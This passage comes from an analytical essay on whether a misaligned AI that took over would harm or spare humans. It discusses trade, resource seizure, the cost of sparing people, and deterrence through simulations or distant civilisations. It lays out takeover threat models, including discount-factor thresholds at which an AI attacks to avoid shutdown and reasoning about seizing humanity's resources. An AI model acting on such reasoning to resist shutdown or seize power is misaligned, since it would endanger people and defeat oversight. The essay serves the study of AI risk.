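|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |

Suppose each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. Freedonia is better at making both, but it gives up 22.5 buns to make ten hot dogs, while Sylvania gives up only 15. The buns given up are the opportunity cost of the hot dogs. Sylvania's is lower, so it has the comparative advantage in hot dogs. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

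Now suppose that Freedonia could conquer Sylvania without effort or loss and fill its land with machines that made 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Conquest would save Freedonia all 26 hours, while trade saves it one. Ricardo's theory shows that trade is better than no trade, not that it is better than conquest. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans didn't necessarily gain more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land, because their land may have been worth more to Europeans than their labour.

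The theory also doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on. Suppose an AI could do a day's human work with resources worth $2. It would pay a person up to $2 to do the work instead, and both would gain if the person had no better use for the day. But if food for a day costs $3, the worker still starves. Horses were in this position after cars arrived. They could still pull carts, but it wasn't always profitable to feed them, and people sent many to glue factories. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* uses the same example to separate what the theory implies from what people read into it. Thompson's footnote shows why an AI might gain from letting humans specialise, but not why the gain would cover the resources they need to stay alive.

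### How long human work could stay valuable

Salib and Goldstein recognise that their proposal for AI contract rights fails if humans have nothing to sell, but they argue that human labour could stay valuable long after AIs surpass people at everything. In their example, a tax lawyer could prepare her own tax return in half an hour but pays an accountant $300 to do it in an hour, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. An AI can copy itself, so it may not be short of time. It would still be short of some other resource, and whether it hires humans depends on how much of that resource they use.

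Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of computer chips, every hour of computing it spends steering repair robots is an hour it can't spend on primes. It therefore gains by hiring people, who don't need chips to live, to look after its servers. It could pay them in energy or medical discoveries, and they might become very rich. But if the AI is short of energy instead, feeding people uses energy it could spend on finding primes. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

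Salib and Goldstein think that trade based on a shortage of chips could last a very long time, since there are infinitely many primes to find. But this shortage seems likely to be temporary. An AI that always wanted more computing would build more chip factories until it ran short of energy, land or materials, which people also need. Better AI might speed this up. Grace (2026), in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, describes AI as the industrialisation of cognitive labour, which has so far come mostly from human brains and will soon be far cheaper and more plentiful. As thinking gets cheaper, the physical resources that people live on are likely to become the main constraint. Salib and Goldstein's argument is therefore much more convincing for the first years or decades after AI overtakes humans than for the distant future.

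Humans might also remain better than AIs at a few jobs for longer than most people expect. Salib and Goldstein suggest that robots could stay clumsier than humans at delicate tasks, and that AIs may struggle to learn some skills for lack of training data. More speculatively, an AI trained on human writing might prefer that humans do certain work. They don't expect any of these advantages to last forever.

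In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) questions the popular argument that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. She argues that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes or finding leaks inside walls. She estimates that a million ants could live on about $3 of sugar a day and might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. We can't make this deal because we can't explain it to the ants, but an AI could talk to people. Even people without useful skills could offer to move out of its way, which would save it the trouble of killing them.

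But communication doesn't always lead to trade. People communicate with horses and dogs well enough to put them to work, but own and breed them instead of bargaining with them. If humans offered to move, they would save the AI only the effort of removing them by force, and they would need somewhere to go that the AI didn't also want. Grace concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us, since ants can do things that we can't.

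Recent economic work mostly predicts that human labour will lose value gradually. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which AI first matches the average person. Workers keep their jobs but earn less, and as AI gets better at coordination, some of the people who coordinated others become unemployed. People remain worth hiring if their wages reflect their productivity relative to AI and the cost of computing, and if those wages exceed what they could get without the job. Being able to turn down a job protects workers only if they have another way to live. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek on how output could rise rapidly while wages fall, depending partly on how easily AI can substitute for people.

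*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that humans would keep the work of checking AI output and deciding what AIs should aim for the longest. Checking matters because unverified work exposes firms to liability. The paper expects this job to fall to an ever smaller group of experts and calls the human advantage "strictly provisional". That advantage might not exist at all under an AI that had taken over. An AI that no court can reach has no liability to avoid, and a misaligned one doesn't need people to set its goals, so these jobs could be among the first to lose their value.

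### Patience before and after a takeover

In Saklakov's model, greater patience makes an AI more likely to attack, while in Thompson's it makes an AI more likely to spare people. The results are compatible because a patient AI cares about its future rewards, so it has reason to remove humans who might cut off those rewards and to preserve humans who supply them. The same people could threaten its rewards at one time and supply them at another.

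Assuming a takeover is free, certain to succeed and gains the AI only safety from shutdown, Saklakov's formula implies that an AI that faces a 1% risk of shutdown each year will attack if its discount factor δ is above about 0.91. Once in power, with the original values of 100, 30 and 5, it taxes people if δ is at least 0.74.

| AI's discount factor (δ) | While humans can shut it down | Once they can't |
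|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | cooperates | seizes everything |
| 0.8 | cooperates | taxes |
| 0.95 | takes over | taxes |

A moderately patient AI is the safest here, but a more patient one can become much more dangerous if the values change. If the AI could get 27 a year from what it seized, instead of 5, one with δ at 0.95 would take over and then seize everything. A higher risk of shutdown can also give less patient AIs a reason to attack. If that risk were 25% a year, an AI with δ at 0.7 would take over and seize everything, because it is too impatient to settle for taxes even at the original values.

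Some researchers have suggested giving AIs short-term preferences so that they are less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful AI that cared only about the near future would strip people of what they had. But short-term preferences also make an AI less likely to try to get that power in the first place. His warning applies best to an AI that gains power without planning to, for example because people gradually put it in charge of their factories, power grids and armies.

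## What an agent with no rivals gains or loses by harming humans

Suppose an AI has become a singleton and its machines do every job it needs with fewer resources than people would use. Humans can't resist it, and unlike a ruler who lives off taxes, it loses no income if they die. Nothing they do can change its best choice, so the AI faces a decision problem rather than a game.

When an AI has no rivals, deterrence, bargaining and the fear of a first strike no longer affect its choice. But if it wants the space and energy people use, it has a reason to harm them even when it is in no danger. Saklakov's formula leaves out this motive.

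### Melos and Hume's powerless creatures

The Greek historian Thucydides described a negotiation of 416 BC that came close to this situation. Athens sent an army to Melos, a small neutral island, and demanded that the island submit and pay tribute. The Athenian envoys refused to discuss justice, which they thought mattered only between equals. Otherwise, in Richard Crawley's translation, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The Melians therefore appealed to Athens's interests. If Athens attacked a neutral island, they argued, other neutrals would turn against it, and if its empire ever fell, its enemies would show it no mercy. The envoys replied that their subjects would take leniency for weakness. Melos still refused to submit, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

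The conflict between Athens and Melos was still a game, even though Melos had almost no chance of winning. The Melians could have saved their lives by submitting, because Athens wanted their tribute, and both sides argued mostly about how others would react. An agent with no rivals has nobody to impress, unless it suspects that there are rivals it can't see. It can therefore ignore the Melians' arguments for mercy, but it also lacks Athens's reason for making an example of its victims.

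In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, because rules of justice and property are useful only between parties with some degree of equality. The creatures would have to give up whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would restrain us. Hume thought animals were clearly in this position. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see American Indians in the same way, and had abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them.

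If an AI takes the place of humans in Hume's example, his point about justice corresponds to the loss of deterrence and bargaining. His point about compassion is harder to apply to an AI. Hume could take compassion for granted because he thought it was part of human nature, but an AI would have it only if its training happened to produce it.

### Four routes to harm

An AI could have a motive to harm people even if it had no rivals. People need sunlight, farmland, water and a narrow range of temperatures, and an AI could use the same matter, energy and space for its own projects. It could also use living things as fuel. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, cite an estimate that an average square metre of land holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter and receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. Burning all this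 living matter would therefore yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, but an indifferent AI would still do it if the energy were worth the effort.

An AI with no rivals might also kill people to stop them from building one, since humans who have built one superintelligence might build another. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that taking people apart would be easier than designing a surveillance system they could never get around. One commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. In another comment, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced civilization could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

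This motive requires an opponent, though a potential one is enough. If humans could reassure the AI, for example by handing over every chip factory, its choice would depend on theirs again and the situation would be a game. But an AI that could close the factories itself wouldn't need humans to agree, and once it had closed them it would have much less reason to kill anyone.

An AI that has no rivals and wants nothing people have could still kill them as a side effect of large projects. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), suggests that rapid industrial growth might boil the oceans. The AI could avoid this by building more slowly or moving its factories into space, so whether people die depends on how much it would give up to spare them. Christiano thinks this kind of damage is more important and more plausible than the AI enclosing the Sun.

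Finally, an AI might have goals that concern humans directly. Its training would be full of people, so it could come to want them to be different, or even to suffer. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. If AIs do take over, he gives roughly an 8% chance that such goals lead to many deaths and a 4% chance that they lead to extinction. An AI with these goals would also have reason to act on them without an opponent, even if sparing people took few resources, because harming or changing them would be its aim.

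### A formal model of taking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a mathematical model to find out when an agent would take resources from a part of the universe it doesn't care about. They divide the universe into regions, each with a finite number of possible states. At every step, the agent chooses an action in each region. Some actions use resources from a common pool, and some add resources to it. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state, and its utility is the sum of these values. It knows exactly what every action will do, and it picks the feasible plan with the highest utility.

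Suppose the agent's utility doesn't depend on the state of the region where humans live. A "cheap lunch" in that region is a plan that adds to the agent's pool of resources and gives back whatever it borrows. The paper's example is solar panels, which take energy to build but later generate more than they used. The formal definition is stricter because it requires every step to give back what it used. If a cheap lunch is compatible with an optimal plan for the other regions, at least one optimal plan includes taking new resources from the human region. This result is weak because leaving the resources alone might be equally good.

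The result becomes much stronger if the resources are useful. Let u be the best total the agent can reach in the other regions without anything from the human region, and let G be a total it can reach there with the help of a cheap lunch. If G is greater than u, every optimal plan takes resources from the human region. An agent that cares somewhat about that region does the same if

G > u + Δ

where Δ is the largest difference that the state of the human region can make to its utility. The proof is short. Taking the resources could at worst turn the best possible state of the human region into the worst, which costs the agent Δ, so it is still worthwhile if the gain elsewhere is larger. For example, an agent that can reach 100 without the resources and 103 with them will certainly take them if Δ is 2. If Δ is 5, the theorem doesn't settle what it will do.

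The agent can leave a region alone if taking its resources would use up more than it gained, if it had no use for more resources, or if it cared enough about what happened there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find it implausible that taking Earth's resources would use up more than the agent gained, since humans already extract them at a surplus. Larger supplies elsewhere don't change this, because the agent can mine both the asteroids and Earth. Yudkowsky doubts that a superintelligence would run out of uses for resources. He expects it to have a messy collection of goals, and more energy would always help it serve at least one of them slightly better. He adds that if a company's AI went off to live quietly with one solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

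None of this shows that the agent would harm anyone. An action counts as taking resources if it adds anything new to the pool, so both buying zinc from people and strip-mining their cities would count. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the agent would trade if trade brought it more than force. But they think a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would have better options than trade. Thompson and his critics disagree about this same assumption about the value of human work.

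Caring about a region may not protect the people in it either. In the paper's toy example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. Its utility is the number of 1s, with more weight on some regions than others. Suppose the human region contains 0110, the pattern people prefer, and the only other region contains 0000. If the agent gives the human region no weight, it destroys all four human bits and uses the energy to turn the other four into 1s. If the human region were the only one and the agent valued the 1s in it, it would destroy one 0 to change the other, leaving three 1s. People lose their pattern in both cases because the agent doesn't value it, even when it values the 1s in their region.

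Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* counts the paper among the power-seeking theorems, and Tarsney's objection that these theorems assume too much about the environment applies to it. In the model, regions affect each other only through the common pool, so other side effects are left out. An agent that enclosed the Sun but never touched Earth would count as having left Earth alone. A plan's value also depends only on the final state, so delay doesn't reduce it, although delay may be the agent's largest loss from sparing humans.

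### What it would cost to spare humans

Let c be the cost of sparing, meaning what the AI gives up by leaving humans alive with the resources they need. It is easiest to measure as a share of everything the AI could otherwise achieve. Let w be the weight the AI gives to human survival, in the same units. The AI spares humans if

w > c

An AI with no concern for humans (w = 0) harms them if doing so brings it even a slight net gain (c > 0). If harming them would take more effort than it was worth, c is negative and even an indifferent AI leaves them alone.

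Some people argue that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky answers with a calculation about sunlight. An AI could build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors that captures all of a star's light, and Earth would then go dark unless the AI left a gap. At Earth's distance from the Sun, d, sunlight has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth blocks a disc with an area of πR², where R is its radius. Its share of the light is therefore

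πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

Earth has a radius of 6.37 million metres and orbits 149.6 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking for this share to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire worth $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he has no reason to give $77 to a cause that means nothing to him. Similarly, a small c gives the agent no reason to spare humans if w is zero.

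Keeping people alive would take much less than all of Earth's sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the light that reaches Earth. This would be a smaller share of the AI's energy as it expanded. If it captured the light of a billion stars like the Sun, even all of Earth's sunlight would be less than one part in a billion billion of its total. Diminishing returns would reduce the AI's loss further but could never bring it to zero.

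The AI loses more by leaving resources to humans at the start, when Earth is its only base, because this delays all its later growth. Suppose its industry doubles every year, and leaving humans a fifth of Earth's usable resources means it starts with 80% of the industry it could have had. It would then reach every later size about four months late. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Christiano similarly guesses that the AI's total gain from killing humans would be between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion.

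These estimates include resources but not impatience. If sparing humans postpones everything the AI wants by t years, the AI loses a fraction 1 − δ^t of the value of its future, where δ is its yearly discount factor.

| Yearly discount factor (δ) | Cost of one month's delay | Cost of one year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 part in 114 | 1 part in 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 part in 1200 | 1 part in 100 |
| 0.999999 | 1 part in 12 million | 1 part in 1 million |

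An AI with δ at 0.99 is patient enough to tax productive subjects for centuries, but a month's delay would reduce the value of its future by a fraction nearly two million times Earth's share of the Sun's output. For the delay to reduce that value by only a billionth, the AI could discount the future by no more than about one part in 80 million a year. The very small estimates therefore apply only to an AI with almost no preference for having things sooner. Greenblatt recognises this exception and adds that most impatient AIs would also be more willing to accept a deal from humans before any takeover.

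AIs with rivals would also give up more by sparing humans. If several AIs were fighting over the solar system, a lead of a few days might decide which of them got most of it, so none could slow down for people without risking its share. Christiano thought this was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. In Thompson's "market for theft", rival AIs protect people who have something to offer, but people with nothing to offer would be safer under a single AI that was in no hurry.

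An AI that cared only slightly about humans might keep them alive in whatever way used the fewest resources. Greenblatt thinks it could destroy the biosphere while keeping people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which might take around a trillionth of its resources. An AI with a w of one part in a hundred billion would give up that much to save people's minds, if a scan preserves them, but it would not keep the Earth habitable if that took a billionth.

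### Whether a little care would be enough

Since sparing humans could take so little of an AI's resources, much depends on whether a misaligned AI would care about them at all. Christiano thinks there is a good chance it would. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and humanity would spend much more than that on causes such as preserving nature, being kind to fictional characters or respecting gods it doesn't believe in. He expects an AI's preferences to be similarly messy, and sees many ways it might come to care slightly about the civilization that made it. He could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance that it would care to 50%, but not to 10%.

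Yudkowsky replies that an agent with money to spare still has to choose what to spend it on. If Arnault spent $77 on each random cause, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them, and there are far more possible causes than that. This is convincing if human survival is a random cause, but an AI trained on human writing, and largely on tasks that humans set, would encounter people more than almost anything else. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that frequent contact with people isn't enough to make an AI care about them. They suspect that picking up preferences from one's surroundings is a human quirk, perhaps a result of peer pressure and a tribal past.

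Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that the AI could care about humans in the wrong way. Suppose it spent a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity to end. It might enforce the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous. Its preferences would also affect each other. People who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to edit them first. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would have to care in exactly the right way, which is hard to achieve.

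Many of these outcomes would be terrible, but people would survive in several of them, so the argument gives more reason to doubt a good future than to doubt survival. In the comments on his post, Soares says he considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he doesn't count an optimized copy of humanity as survival, and he thinks the question matters little compared with losing the rest of the universe. Greenblatt also counts a change as death if the person would consider it as bad as dying. Much of the disagreement is about what to call these outcomes.

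The substantive question is what the AI would care about. Christiano argues that people who try to help a weaker creature usually stop if it objects, and that they don't need a perfect theory of its interests to avoid killing it. This seems right about people. It would also be true of an AI that cared slightly about what humans want, but not of one that cared slightly about some feature of humans that it could improve, like the 1s in the Bit Universe.

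Even the right kind of care might be too weak, because an AI that cares slightly about humans may not be willing to give them even a small share of its resources. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses one unit of utility for each person it kills, gains 1000 from using a star itself and would gain only 10 from giving the star to humans. Killing eight billion people would reduce its utility as much as losing eight million stars. It would never give humans a star, but the reader expects it to slow its expansion to keep them alive.

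Whether the AI spares humans depends on how many stars it can reach. Suppose it can reach 10²⁰ stars and would lose a billionth of them by sparing humans. That is 100 billion stars, far more than the eight million it would give up to save everyone, so it lets everyone die. A larger universe makes sparing Earth a smaller sacrifice only for an AI that divides its resources among its goals in fixed shares. If the AI instead values human lives at a fixed number of stars, even a short delay loses it more stars in a larger universe, and it is more likely to refuse the delay.

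Greenblatt estimates these odds in what he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He gives an 85% chance that AIs which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, partly because others might reward them for it. He allows a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AIs were impatient, were racing each other, or never got round to such a minor priority. Together these give about a 70% chance that small motives exist and suffice. After some adjustments, including a 30% chance of much stronger motives, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial growth at 15%. Including deaths during the takeover and AIs with goals that concern humans raises the chance of extinction to about 25%, and he expects about half of all people now alive to die. For an AI that has already won, the relevant figure is lower, roughly 19%, since nobody is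 left to fight.

The reader who proposed the example with the stars accepts the reasoning but puts the chance that the AI would care even a little about humans at no more than 10–15%. Replacing 85% with 15% and multiplying by the same 80% lowers the result from about 70% to 12%, so almost everything depends on that first guess. The reader argues that an AI which has taken over is one whose training failed, and that developers who could make it care about humans in the right way could probably have prevented the takeover. Christiano responds to this kind of argument that humans are somewhat kind to weaker species even though no one guided their evolution toward that kindness.

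Greenblatt and Christiano assume a takeover for the sake of argument. Whether AI development is heading for one is a separate debate. In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, Byrnes puts Yudkowsky and Soares on one side and almost everyone who works on or studies large language models on the other. That debate also bears on how an AI would treat people after a takeover, because the same training would shape both its willingness to take over and its treatment of them. An otherwise decent AI that took over because of a small flaw would probably still have some care for humans. But if the AI had only ever pretended to be good, its years of acting kindly would be no evidence that it cared about anyone.

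## Rivals that a singleton may be unable to rule out

An AI that rules the Earth can be sure that no human will punish it, but it may be less sure that nothing else will. It might create a rival by accident or meet one in space, or the world it rules might be a simulation that someone else controls. Each possibility would give it a reason to consider how others might react to its treatment of humans, as the Melians asked Athens to do.

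### Agents it would have to create

A superintelligence might need helpers, and its helpers could turn on it. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that this danger could stop an AI from seeking power. His example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips.

Gans starts from a "jungle" economy, a model by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein in which a stronger agent can take everything from any weaker one. The stronger agent loses nothing by using its power, and weaker agents can't join forces. If the AI is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources, the only equilibrium is that it takes everything.

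A new AI would first have to invest in strength. Suppose people hold 100 units of resources in equal shares, and the AI must spend 40y² units to become strong enough to rob the weakest fraction y of them. Its net gain is 100y − 40y², which is largest, at 60 units, when it robs everyone. If it must spend 100y² units instead, it does best to rob half the population, for a net gain of 25. The AI seizes everything if each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses.

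Gans then adds two assumptions that reverse the result. An AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specialised goals, and to gain power it needs an AI that specialises in gaining power. That specialist would become stronger than the AI that made it and would spend everything it could reach on gaining more power. If the paperclip AI switched the specialist on, it would end up with no paperclips, so it never does. It can still use research AIs, because they have no means of robbing it. Since it never becomes strong enough to rob anyone either, it has to trade for its materials, and Gans concludes that humans can't be worse off because of it.

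The AI must therefore believe that any delegate strong enough to rob humans would also rob its maker. Gans considers whether the AI could give the delegate the goal of handing over whatever it seized. He doubts this would work, because the delegate could never be certain that it had finished and might keep gathering power just in case. He leaves open whether an AI could improve itself and keep its goals without creating a separate agent. If an AI could do this, his argument would fail and the AI would take everything.

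Thompson replies to Gans by assuming that the AI can control its sub-agents. This doesn't refute Gans, but it seems a fair assumption about a superintelligence, which might use copies of itself that share its goal of making paperclips. The AI also doesn't need to be certain that a delegate is loyal. If trade brings it 6 units, a loyal specialist would bring it 60, and a disloyal one would bring it nothing, it should switch the specialist on if it thinks loyalty is more than 10% likely. Human developers build AIs without being certain they can control them, and an AI could take the same risk.

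Gans's argument gives little reason to think humans would be safe from an AI that has already taken control. Such an AI might hesitate to build a smarter successor, or to send machines to distant stars where it couldn't supervise them, but it could clear people off their farmland without creating anything stronger than itself.

### Civilizations it might meet

A singleton on Earth could have equals elsewhere. If it expected to meet a stronger civilization, it might want a record of treating weaker species well.

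The same belief could also make the AI more dangerous. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If aliens are expanding towards Earth, they will also claim space during that year, and Matolcsi estimates the total loss at up to one part in 100 million. An AI that saw aliens mainly as competitors for space could therefore lose up to fifty times as much by slowing down for humans.

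Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers powers that an AI might never meet. By "cosmic host" he means the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scale. They could be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, because it could exist in several ways. For example, if the universe is flat, uniform on large scales and simply connected, it is infinite and contains infinitely many advanced civilizations.

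The host could influence an AI on Earth that it cannot reach, even if no signal ever passes between them. Suppose a distant civilization predicts how the AI will behave and, if it expects good behaviour, makes something the AI values. An AI that cares about what exists there then has a reason to behave well. Bostrom thinks the host's members might also come to share norms, either because advanced minds end up wanting similar things or because they adapt to predictions of each other's choices. Even an AI with no morals would then have a prudent reason to follow those norms.

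But the norms might not favour humans. Bostrom wants humans to be humble towards the host and warns that caring only about our own species may be objectionable. He suggests that the host may want us to build superintelligence, and may care more about whether the result is cooperative than about its particular goals. If most of the host's members were products of failed alignment and all shared one goal, they might prefer that humans fail too. The host could protect weak species because each member might meet something stronger, or it could let whoever controls a region do as they like there.

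*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that Bostrom's idea relies on poorly grounded assumptions about what advanced AIs and aliens want and whether their thinking would converge. This is a serious problem for an AI deciding how to treat humans, since it can't follow a norm it can't identify. Bostrom notes that some prudential reasons for obeying norms depend on uncertainty, so an AI might spare humans only until it learned who was observing it.

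### A simulation that tests how it treats humans

Humans could try to make clear in advance what one possible observer would want. In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed on a mailing list that people promise to simulate rogue AIs, so that a real one could never be sure it wasn't in a simulation. He developed the idea on a blog, where the post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) compares it to a thought experiment by Elga, a philosopher. In the thought experiment, Dr. Evil learns that he may be a duplicate whom his enemies will torture unless he surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, but was "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion.

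In Nelson's main example, Alice would build a friendly AI and Bob would build a rogue one by mistake. Nobody can tell which of them is the better engineer, so they toss a coin to decide who builds the AI. Before the toss, Alice promises that if she wins, her AI will build a copy of Bob's and show it everything it would have seen if Bob had won. The copy keeps its reward if it leaves people reasonable freedom, and otherwise Alice's AI shuts it off.

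If Bob wins, his AI can't tell whether it is the original or the copy. Ignoring human interests is worth 1 to the original and 0 to the copy, while restraint is worth 0.999 to either. Bob's AI therefore shows restraint if it thinks the chance that it is the copy is above 0.1%.

Nelson thought the strategy would probably fail but was worth trying. The AI might destroy the world before it considered the question, or its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), he added that the AI might ignore coercion as a matter of policy or retaliate against it. He also worried that humans might not keep the promise. This is the credibility problem of ordinary deterrence, because by the time people can punish the copy, they are already safe and gain nothing from punishing it.

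Matolcsi proposes reward instead of punishment. If humans succeed in building an aligned superintelligence, they would use it to run many simulations of societies that are about to build one. An AI that takes over in a simulation passes the test if it prevents other dangerous AIs, leaves humans unharmed, and changes its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. The simulators would then give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that harms people, or that investigates whether it is in a simulation before changing its code, would get at best a server to run on.

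Let s be the AI's estimate of the chance that it is in such a simulation. By sparing humans, it gains ten planets with probability s and gives up one planet with probability 1 − s. Sparing them is the better choice if 10s > 1 − s, or s > 1/11 (about 9%). Simulators could raise s by running more simulations, or lower the threshold by offering a larger reward.

The change to the AI's code has to come early, while the AI still suspects that it is in a simulation. As it spread across the galaxy, it would find it harder to believe that anyone had simulated so much space, but the change would already prevent it from harming the people on Earth. *Message to Any Future AI* argues instead that the doubt could last because simulations may be nested, so an AI that escaped from one could still be in another.

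Matolcsi would ask for more from an AI that wanted only to survive. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor aligned with humans, give it a 50% chance if it merely spared humans, and give it at most a 25% chance if it harmed humans needlessly. He makes even the worst result better for the AI than never having existed, partly so that it won't treat the offer as a threat.

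Even a successful offer might not prevent a violent takeover. The simulators would reduce the AI's reward for each person it killed, but a few planets matter little to an AI that might win the whole universe by striking quickly. Matolcsi accepts that the AI might use weapons of mass destruction to win and start sparing people only afterwards.

### Whether the simulators would pay, and could afford to

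In a comment on Matolcsi's essay, Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations too. It could fill them with young AIs that were free to kill humans without penalty, so that its younger self would expect to be in one of those. Matolcsi replied that the AI would have to outbid humans, not just run more simulations. Some people would give up ten planets to save one inhabited planet, but an AI that valued every planet equally would never give up more than one planet for Earth.

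Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that people could bind their descendants to the plan. He compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his future wealth on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. The AI also wouldn't need to be certain that the simulators would keep their word. If it thought the chance was 50%, the threshold for s would rise only from 9% to about 17%.

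Nate Soares raised a harder problem. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split the world into branches, and people in the branches where humanity succeeds would be giving up resources to save people in the others. Someone might give humanity a 20% chance of success because they don't know whether success is nearly certain or nearly impossible, so the share of branches that succeed could be far from a fifth. If success depended on 75 lucky coin tosses, only one branch in about 38 billion trillion would succeed. Soares calculated that people in those branches would struggle to buy a single star for the rest, even if they spent everything they had.

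Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt replied that the odds can't be as low as Soares's figure if one person's work on AI safety matters at all. A chance event decades ago could have decided whether a particular researcher was born. If that researcher's work improves humanity's chances by even one in ten billion, chance events must be able to save at least roughly that share of branches. This is a good answer to Soares's figure, but it doesn't show that the successful branches would have enough resources for the plan. If only one branch in ten billion succeeded, and each of the others needed one five-billionth of a branch's resources as compensation for a year's delay, the total would be twice what the successful branches owned.

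After a private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares accepted that the trade could work in some cases. Simulators could look for real alien species about to launch a misaligned AI and copy those situations, which would make their simulations much harder to rule out. Humans might then survive because of aliens rather than luckier humans. Soares had already suggested that aliens might buy humans from the AI. Whether people would live freely on Earth would depend on what the buyers wanted.

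### Distant agents that reason alike

Simulations may not be necessary if an AI treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents choose. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality in a 1983 column for *Scientific American*. He argued that two equally rational players in a prisoner's dilemma should expect to make the same choice. If their choices must match, each does better when both cooperate than when both defect.

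Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty acquaintances. Each made one choice, without consulting the others, and played it against all nineteen of them. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would have earned $57 if all had cooperated, but fourteen defected. The defectors earned $43 each and the six cooperators earned $15 each.

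These payoffs have the same proportions as those in Salib and Goldstein's first game between humans and an AI. If the other player makes the same choice as you with probability m, cooperating is worth 3m and defecting is worth m + 5(1 − m), so cooperating is better if m is above about 71%. Under standard game theory, this calculation is mistaken because your choice doesn't cause the other player's, so defecting is still dominant. An AI that considers only what its actions cause would therefore defect and ignore distant agents that merely reason as it does.

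Caspar Oesterheld extended Hofstadter's argument in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents that reason in similar ways but can never communicate. An agent that gives weight to the others' values has evidence that they are giving weight to its own. Oesterheld argues that they should all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's goals if they are to get the full benefit.

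To join in, an AI must believe that such agents exist and that its choice is evidence about theirs. It must also care about what happens beyond its reach. An AI that values paperclips anywhere could gain from paperclips in another galaxy, but an AI that wants only its own reward signal could not. Matolcsi considers his plan essentially a trade of this kind, in which an AI on Earth spares humans and a distant civilization that cares about creatures like us makes more paperclips than the AI gave up.

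Powerless humans couldn't be partners in such a trade, because an AI gains nothing by cooperating with them. They would have to rely on the values of the powerful agents taking part. Those agents might give a lot of weight to saving others who are losing control of their AIs if enough of them come from species that nearly did so themselves. If most are misaligned AIs, the weighted sum of their values might favour paperclips and other goals over people.

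### How a one-in-a-million belief could matter

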